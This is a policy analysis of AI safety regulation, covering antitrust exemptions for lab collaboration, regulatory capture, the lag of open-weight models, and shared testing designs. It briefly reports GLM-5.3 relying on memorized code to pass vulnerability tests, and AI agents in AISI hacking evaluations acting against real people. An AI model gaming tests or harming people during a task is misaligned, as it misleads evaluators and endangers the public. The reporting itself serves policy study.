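In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) supports allowing some cooperation, arguing that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when the benefit is clear. Another article in Lawfare adds that the mere perception of antitrust risk can deter cautious companies.

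Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced an exemption in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

1. Companies could exchange information or assistance about listed risks, such as stolen models, weapons and loss of control.
2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

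In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct had another purpose. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists several AI safety groups among the bill's endorsers, and Google is the only frontier developer on the list. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports the bill, and Schnabel runs one of the groups that endorsed it.

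The bill has weaker protection against abuse for agreed delays than for information-sharing. It states that its exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it has no such statement about delays. Companies would not have to wait for the Justice Department's approval, and the department would have to keep their notices secret. If the companies proved their purpose, the Attorney General could stop the agreement only by showing that it would probably increase security risks overall, and harm to competition would not be enough.

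Congress could close these gaps simply by applying the same prohibitions to delays, publishing a redacted version of each notice and giving every agreement an end date. It could also require companies that share warnings and test methods to offer them to small developers on equal terms, which the bill does not do.

Critics oppose any exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can already share safety information without colluding. She argues that the threat of lawsuits makes investors wary of dangerous products, and that a cartel could escape that pressure. She also argues that capturing one federal agency is not enough to block enforcement,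 because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too.

Anthropic says that complying with a federal regime should not give a developer immunity from state liability law, so Teachout's general charge that the companies want to escape ordinary law does not fit all of them. Liability deters less when a developer could not pay the damages.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports a November 2026 poll in which most antitrust specialists rejected a statutory exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One worried that courts might start to weigh competition against safety, which the Supreme Court refused to do in 1978 when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for the public.

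The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. A former FTC general counsel, in a comment published by the Mercatus Center, asked for clearer guidance on joint standards and safety testing. Companies can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge their plan. ProMarket recommends requesting one for joint defences against AI-enabled hacking, to keep the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel.

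Guidance is probably enough for shared testing and warnings about threats. It would do less for an agreed slowdown, because a review letter does not bind private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. If a slowdown is necessary, a law ordering one would be better than a private agreement, because it would also bind developers that refused to join and legislators would have to defend it in public.

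Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

### Safeguards on who writes the rules

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are susceptible to capture. Since outsiders can rarely prove a lobbyist's motive, safeguards should work regardless of it.

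One option is to reserve board seats by firm size. FINRA's board has three seats for small firms, one for a mid-sized firm and three for large firms, and members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. Gondwe similarly wants a public-interest majority on FARO's board, along with independently managed funding required by law and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies.

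The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so a seat for small developers might represent a single company, and that company could become hostile to the next entrant. Businesses that buy AI models would be useful additional members because they benefit from competition and suffer if a model is unsafe. Seats have limited value unless the body pays for their holders' time and technical advice.

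If a regulator publishes the reasons for its decisions, a rejected developer can compare its treatment with that of others. Google would keep audit reports confidential, while Anthropic would have evaluators publish their reviews, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Gondwe's compromise is a public summary with similar exceptions. The summary should at least state which standard a model failed and whether other models have passed it, because a regulator that gives no reasons could favour an incumbent without anyone noticing.

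Limits on an agency's discretion protect developers from arbitrary decisions. Under safeguards Anthropic suggests, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could also appeal to a court through a fast process. Speed is especially important for a small company. An entrant that spends $10 million a month would spend $60 million during a six-month appeal, even if it won.

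Under the first limit, the agency could not stop a model it considered dangerous if every evaluator had missed the problem. The limit also makes the evaluators a more attractive target for capture. Anthropic suggests that government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. Random assignment would also keep an incumbent from steering a harsh evaluator towards a rival.

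The law that governs FINRA prohibits rules that burden competition more than is necessary or appropriate for the law's purposes, and Congress could put the same condition on FARO. Before a safety rule took effect, an antitrust agency could review its effect on competition by estimating its fixed cost, identifying developers that might leave or never enter, and looking for a cheaper way to get the same protection. The agency should publish its findings by a fixed deadline, because an incumbent could use an open-ended review to stall a rule it disliked. It should have no veto, since its staff are experts in markets rather than in biological weapons.

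## Capability measurements: can small developers build dangerous models?

Exempting small developers adds little risk if only the largest developers can build dangerous models. The best available evidence on this is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Most of the top open-weight models come from companies, many of them Chinese, that trail the leading developers, so the lag shows roughly how long a dangerous capability takes to spread beyond the leading developers.

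### How long the lag is

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale, to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

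Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculated an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index between January and May 2026.

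These estimates cover different models, dates and tests, so they don't prove that hacking ability spreads more slowly than other abilities. Two government bodies tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, with mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts the model about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also gives a lag of four months on 70 short hacking tasks, but almost seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

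| Estimate | Test and model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index, average of leading open models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General tests, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
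| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the test. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so the lag there has shrunk. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* finds that the lag shrinks on one popular index but stays just under five months when averaged over 18 benchmarks.

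A lag in months can also hide a large gap in scores. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 until April, when a new one scores 80. By Raschka's method, an open model released in August is four months behind whether it scores 51 or 80.

### Equal scores, unequal models

Developers can train on the questions in public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public mathematics test, level with three leading American models. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, while the American models scored 60.7% to 80.1%. Lambert (2026), in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, likewise considers closed models more robust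 and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

Memorization also helped GLM-5.3 when the security company Irregular asked it to find flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models.

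But a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford.

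### Why compute is a loosening proxy

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers might have a dangerous model. Epoch AI's data, which Edwards and Emberson publish with their estimate, show that compute is now only loosely related to capability. An 8-point gap on Epoch's general index is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
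|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 but misses Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. If the speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is right, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the compute.

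Part of the reason is that developers keep finding better algorithms and data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to this later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

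Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower skip much of the leader's work. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a mid-sized open model, Qwen-32B. When trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, the model solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics contest. When trained by trial and error instead, it solved 47%. A count of the compute used to train the smaller model would leave out the compute that went into R1. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps a follower catch up more than overtake. A leader that restricts access to a new model probably delays copying as well as misuse.

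Users can also make a model more capable by letting it work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. It reports that the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). No threshold based on training compute would detect this gain. Cheap models make long runs easier to afford. In AISI's tests, one long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. But more runs don't always make up for a weaker model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as closed models that were seven months older.

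Compute thresholds work worst for specialized biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and need far less compute. ESM3, a leading protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, which cover only general-purpose models. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models of this kind to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, and making them took expert laboratory work. Such a model therefore adds more to a skilled biologist's abilities than to a novice's, but an academic group or a small company can train one.

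### Small revenue, large budget

The companies behind the best open-weight models are small only by some measures. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which the state laws' heavier duties begin. But CAISI puts its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. Selling new shares worth 1% of that would raise $650 million, about six times its 2025 revenue. If Z.ai's revenue kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it would first pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai would not count as large until January 2029 under a law that uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

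A publicly funded developer may have no revenue. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world, has released an open-weight model. The lag therefore measures how quickly others follow the leaders, and is weaker evidence of what a company with 20 employees and little money could do.

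A small developer probably could not train a dangerous general-purpose model from scratch. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs €30 million, in line with the European Commission's estimate, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about €17 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A start-up with wealthy investors could pay that. A poorer one could download GLM-5.3, which can already write exploits, and train it further for much less money.

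Revenue is therefore a poor way to identify developers that cannot build dangerous models. Total spending on AI is a better measure because it covers a company like Z.ai if its budget is large enough, but it still misses specialized biology models and modified open-weight models.

### What a few months are worth

The case for binding only the leading developers is that dangerous capabilities have usually appeared in their models first. In AISI's tests, the most capable model has been a closed one ever since testing began in 2023. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, the company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders, who found more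 than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has strong capabilities of the same kind, followed within about five months.

This head start is valuable if defenders can use it. If they learned of 10,000 flaws and could fix 1,500 a month, an attacker who got an equally good open-weight model after three months would find 5,500 left to exploit. After seven months, none would remain. The lag estimates therefore range from one that would leave a serious problem to one that would leave a manageable one, and nobody knows in advance which will prove right. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three months later.

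Defenders cannot use the time as well in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes many months even in an emergency, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. General-purpose open models do not seem to be far behind in biology either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. An exemption for followers is therefore much riskier for biological capabilities than for cyber ones.

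A lag of three to seven months is also shorter than most legal timetables. If a leader's model first shows a dangerous capability in February, an exempt follower could match it between May and September, but a law whose thresholds come up for review each January would not change until the following year. An exemption would therefore be safe only if it ended automatically once a follower's model reached a listed capability.

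Testing leading developers' models before release does not have to shorten defenders' head start. If a month of tests delays a leader's model and followers keep to their own schedules, the lag between public releases falls from, say, four months to three. Defenders still get the full four months if they have access during the month of testing, as they did with Mythos Preview. Leaders also have models internally before release, so a rule requiring tests at that stage could give defenders more time than estimates based on the published lags.

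### Foreign open-weight models

Governments have little legal power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that neither mandatory safeguards nor export bans can stop the spread of hacking ability, so governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. Mozilla, which favours open models, says that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would mostly have stopped law-abiding companies from using the models, since criminals could still have downloaded them.

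Uren is right about capabilities that are already public, but the lag exists because some capabilities are not public. Rules for domestic leaders still cover the next dangerous capability during the months when only those leaders have it. Strong security also prevents a foreign developer from closing the gap by stealing the weights.

A government can also test foreign models. CAISI tested a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and published its assessment about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Testing after release is too late to prevent the release, but it can be soon enough to warn defenders, and it costs the developer nothing. Foreign developers may also cooperate to some extent. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safety and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at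 hacking* (2026).

Free foreign models also weaken the case for imposing costly duties on a small domestic developer whose model is no more dangerous. If an attacker can download GLM-5.3, restricting an equally capable American model prevents few attacks, but the compliance cost could still drive its developer out of the market. The duties would prevent much more harm if the developer's model could do something dangerous that no freely available model can.

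## Worked comparison: tiered, scaled and shared designs

A small developer is a hard case for any safety rule when its model is more dangerous than anything people can freely download. Company C is such a developer in the hypothetical example below, where all figures are illustrative.

| Hypothetical developer | Yearly revenue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | Incumbent at the frontier |
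| B | $300 million | Near the frontier, with $800 million a year in research spending |
| C | $50 million | Small company with a capable open-weight model |
| D | $20 million | Small company whose model has no dangerous capability |

Suppose A, B and C each have a model with a dangerous ability that no freely available model has, and that full testing costs $10 million a year per developer. The cost is set deliberately high, since published estimates for testing and paperwork are nearer $1 million.

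### Who pays and what gets tested

Under a uniform duty, every developer pays for its own full tests. The tiered design covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, roughly the size threshold Anthropic proposes. The scaled design sets each developer's testing budget at 0.05% of its revenue, the share A would spend on full tests. The shared design has a capability trigger, so it covers A, B and C. Each pays $2 million towards its own tests, and a levy on their revenue covers the rest.

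| Design | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays | Dangerous models fully tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $10m (0.05%) | $10m (3.3%) | $10m (20%) | $10m (50%) | 3 of 3 |
| Tiered | $10m (0.05%) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 1 of 3 |
| Scaled | $10m (0.05%) | $150,000 (0.05%) | $25,000 (0.05%) | $10,000 (0.05%) | 1 of 3 |
| Shared, with capability trigger | $25.6m (0.13%) | $2.4m (0.8%) | $2.1m (4.1%) | Nothing | 3 of 3 |

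In the shared design, three full tests cost $30 million. The developers' own payments cover $6 million, which leaves $24 million for the levy. Their combined revenue is $20.35 billion, so the levy rate is about 0.12%. C owes only $59,000 in levy on top of its own $2 million payment.

The uniform duty catches every dangerous model, but D would have to spend half its revenue testing a harmless one. C would leave the market if its remaining profit were less than $10 million, which is likely for a company with $50 million in revenue. B could probably cope, because $10 million is only 1.25% of its research budget. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar tension, in which minimum safety levels increase investment in safety but strict ones may drive the AI supplier out of the market. Its model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

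The tiered design costs the least but misses two of the three dangerous models. Legislators could cover B by lowering the research-spending threshold to $500 million. They could cover C by setting a revenue threshold at $40 million, but C would then face the same 20% burden as under the uniform duty, and the threshold would also cover every harmless company of C's size.

The scaled design gives small companies smaller tests, although it looks the fairest because it takes the same share of revenue from everyone. B's $150,000 would buy 1.5% of a full test, and C's $25,000 only 0.25%. The shared design reduces a small company's bill without reducing the test. American generic-drug fees work this way.

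### The burden left on C

Even in the shared design, C pays 4.1% of its revenue, about 32 times the percentage A pays. Almost all of C's payment is the fixed $2 million. If each developer paid only $500,000 towards its own tests, C's total would fall to about $570,000, or 1.1% of its revenue, and A's would rise to 0.14% of its revenue.

There is some reason to keep a contribution, because a developer that paid nothing might submit every minor version of its model. Its own staff also have to do some of the work, such as preparing the model and answering evaluators' questions. But a contribution that rises with revenue would discourage waste while burdening C less.

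The levy mostly moves costs from B and C to A. The shared design costs $10 million less in total than the uniform duty, but only because D is not tested. Developers would save more if they could share the work itself. If $4 million of the $10 million spent testing each model goes to building tests that also work for other models, three developers could share one set. That would cut the total from $30 million to $22 million, and A's bill from $25.6 million to $17.7 million.

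The levy also depends on a large company paying it. If A moved abroad and escaped the rule, testing B and C would cost $20 million, and their levy would have to raise $16 million from $350 million in revenue. B would owe $15.7 million in total, more than its own test would cost. A law could prevent this by capping what each developer owes at the cost of testing its own models and using public money to cover any shortfall.

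### A capability trigger in use

The US government already has a capability trigger, although it is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, agencies maintain a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The process then has three steps:

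1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
2. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. It has no size test, so it treats B and C the same as A. The government runs the benchmark, so a small firm does not have to pay to find out whether it is covered. But the trigger covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

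The length of the government's access matters a great deal to an entrant. A draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. For a company that spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell, a 14-day delay would cost about $5 million, a 30-day delay $10 million and a 90-day delay $30 million. The 30-day limit could cost such a company as much as the full test in the example, unless it can use the time to finish other work.

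Classifying the benchmark has the advantage of keeping developers from training on it, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether the trigger threshold is sensible. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary framework it finalized in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

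If a law made such a trigger mandatory, someone would have to screen companies like D. Suppose a quick screening test costs $100,000. Screening 300 such companies would cost $30 million, as much as the three full tests. An automated test costing $10,000 would reduce the total to $3 million. A low compute threshold could exclude the least capable general-purpose models from screening, although specialized biology models would need a separate threshold.

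### What shared capacity exists

Britain's AISI is the best-known public tester. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. But the institute relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share their models.

That goodwill proved unreliable in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a newspaper report that the US government had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release, and then reversed its position. A dispute between two governments could keep a small developer off the market if the developer relied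 on the institute for a required test.

A public tester can also stop work for its own reasons. During one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, AI agents with internet access took action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests in real time. The institute reported the incident in August and resumed most testing around the start of October. The pause was sensible, but if the law had required those tests before release, every developer waiting for one would have had to wait longer.

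The American counterpart, which tested GLM-5.2 in July, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a testing platform that month. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A company like C could not easily put together its own private test data.

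Software is the easiest resource to share. AISI released its testing toolkit, Inspect, as free software in 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. Free software removes part of the fixed cost, but a developer still has to pay for specialists to design the tests and for computing power to run them.

California plans to provide some of that computing power through CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 proposed. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, takes effect only once the state funds it, and the state left CalCompute out of its 2026 budget. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then organized the planning consortium with the state agency's approval. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027.

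A state report in November recommended giving independent researchers access to CalCompute to test advanced models, and funding the cluster with a surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organizations. The surcharge is effectively a fixed cost. If A, B and C each pay $10 million for verification, a 5% surcharge costs each of them $500,000, which is 0.0025% of A's revenue and 1% of C's. A levy on revenue could raise the same $1.5 million and cost C less than $4,000.

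Pooled funding for evaluators remains mostly a proposal. Anthropic suggests paying for evaluators with public money or a common industry fund, and supporting new organizations that want to become evaluators. Anthropic would also require evaluators with access to unprotected models to have strong security. This requirement is reasonable, but it adds a fixed cost for evaluators too and may keep their number small.

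### Who gets access, and how fast

None of this capacity yet guarantees a small developer a test. AISI concentrates on the most advanced models, so it would probably test A before B or C. It can test C's open-weight model without C's permission, but only after C has released it. CalCompute's organizers intend it for universities, nonprofits and community groups, so a company might not qualify, though it could still benefit if a university tested its model there and the regulator accepted the results.

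Demand for testers may soon outgrow supply. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In November, California's government also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If every company needed a full test, D would again face the uniform duty, and C would have to wait behind many companies with harmless models.

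A regulator could give priority to models that do worst in a quick screening test. Among models with similar results, it could take developers in turn. It should also publish waiting times for large and small developers, since a persistent difference would be an early sign that the system favours incumbents.

### How an incumbent would attack each design

Suppose A cares only about weakening B and C. Under the tiered design, it would campaign to lower the research-spending threshold from $1 billion to $750 million. That would cover B, which spends $800 million, but still exempt C and D, so A could present itself as a friend of small business.

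In this example the lower line would also make the public safer, because B's model is dangerous. Legislators could ask for published evidence that companies of B's size can build dangerous models, and then have the companies share the testing costs. If A and B split them as in the earlier example, B would pay about $2.2 million instead of $10 million, so A would gain much less from having B covered.

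Under the scaled design, A would argue for a minimum charge to cover administration. A minimum of $1 million would be 0.005% of A's revenue and 5% of D's. The statute can prevent this by setting the charge with a formula that has no minimum. A could also truthfully advertise that only its model had passed full tests, and hospitals or banks might buy from A for that reason. Removing that advantage would require giving every dangerous model the same full test, which means moving to the shared design.

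The shared design gives A more opportunities for abuse because it creates a tester that A can try to control. A would pay 98% of the levy, so a tester that negotiated its budget with the companies would have a strong reason to please A. To prevent this, the statute should fix the levy rate and have a tax authority collect the money. Companies should not be able to withhold it or choose which tester receives it.

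Governments can also pressure a tester. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI were asked to report informally to a White House office. If A had friends there, it might influence decisions about B without contacting the tester. Published criteria and reasons make such interference easier to detect.

Splitting the tester's powers would also help. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models for the NSA, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' money. It accepts that this would take more time and resources. Developers could also use a second approved tester if the first had to stop work, as AISI did.

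A could delay its rivals by using the tester a lot. Suppose the tester handles one model at a time and each test takes four weeks. If A submits three versions of its model the day before C submits one, C waits 12 weeks before its test begins. If C loses $500,000 in profit for each month it waits, the delay adds about $1.4 million to a bill of $2.1 million. Allowing each developer only one model in the queue would cut the wait to four weeks.

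Deadlines are harder to design. If the tester misses a deadline, automatic approval would protect C from delay but might let C release a dangerous model whose weights it could never recall. Automatic approval is reasonable if the model has passed a screening test. If it has failed, the tester should have to hire another approved evaluator at the tester's own expense.

A's last option is to have the rules require something only A has, such as an earlier model to use as a reference, a private collection of test questions or a particular monitoring system. A may not even need to lobby for this. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal standards. Those practices are likely to draw heavily on leading developers' methods, which a later law could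 make mandatory.

A rule can avoid favouring incumbents by stating the result a developer must achieve and accepting any method that achieves it. For example, it could require a developer to detect 95% of simulated attempts to steal its model's weights, without specifying which monitoring system to use. If everyone needs the same input, such as secret test questions, the tester should own it or have a permanent licence to use it.

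### Insurance and private certifiers

Governments could instead require developers to carry insurance against the harm they might cause. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this could reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but only with a carefully designed mandate. Trout favours a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (one that its policyholders own), covering a few major developers. The mandate would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

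Insurers would base premiums on danger rather than size, so D would pay very little. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion of harm and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full payout at 1 in 1,000. The expected yearly payout is $1 million, or 2% of C's revenue. But the insurer would have to test C's model to estimate that chance, so C would still pay the $10 million testing cost through its premium. The policy would also cover only 1% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

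A mutual insurer raises the same question of control as a shared tester. If A were the mutual's largest member, A could help set the terms on which C got the insurance it needed to operate. To prevent this, the law would have to require the mutual to insure any developer on published terms.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which government licenses competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participating developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects the certifiers to compete on cost and methods, which could help small developers. The proposal also includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers.

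The legal protection would probably be worth much more to A than to C. Suppose each faces a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment. Protection is worth $20 million a year to A, so A would pay $10 million for a certificate. If C's assets are worth only $100 million, C cannot lose more than that, so protection is worth at most $1 million a year to it. C would not seek a certificate, and the system would give A a legal advantage while leaving C's dangerous model unexamined.

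California has started to build a market of this kind. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state passed two laws in September 2026. One covers the certification of independent verification organizations, which review AI models for safety risks. The other creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If the state later requires developers to use these verification organizations, it could pay most of C's bill from a levy and assign the organizations at random.
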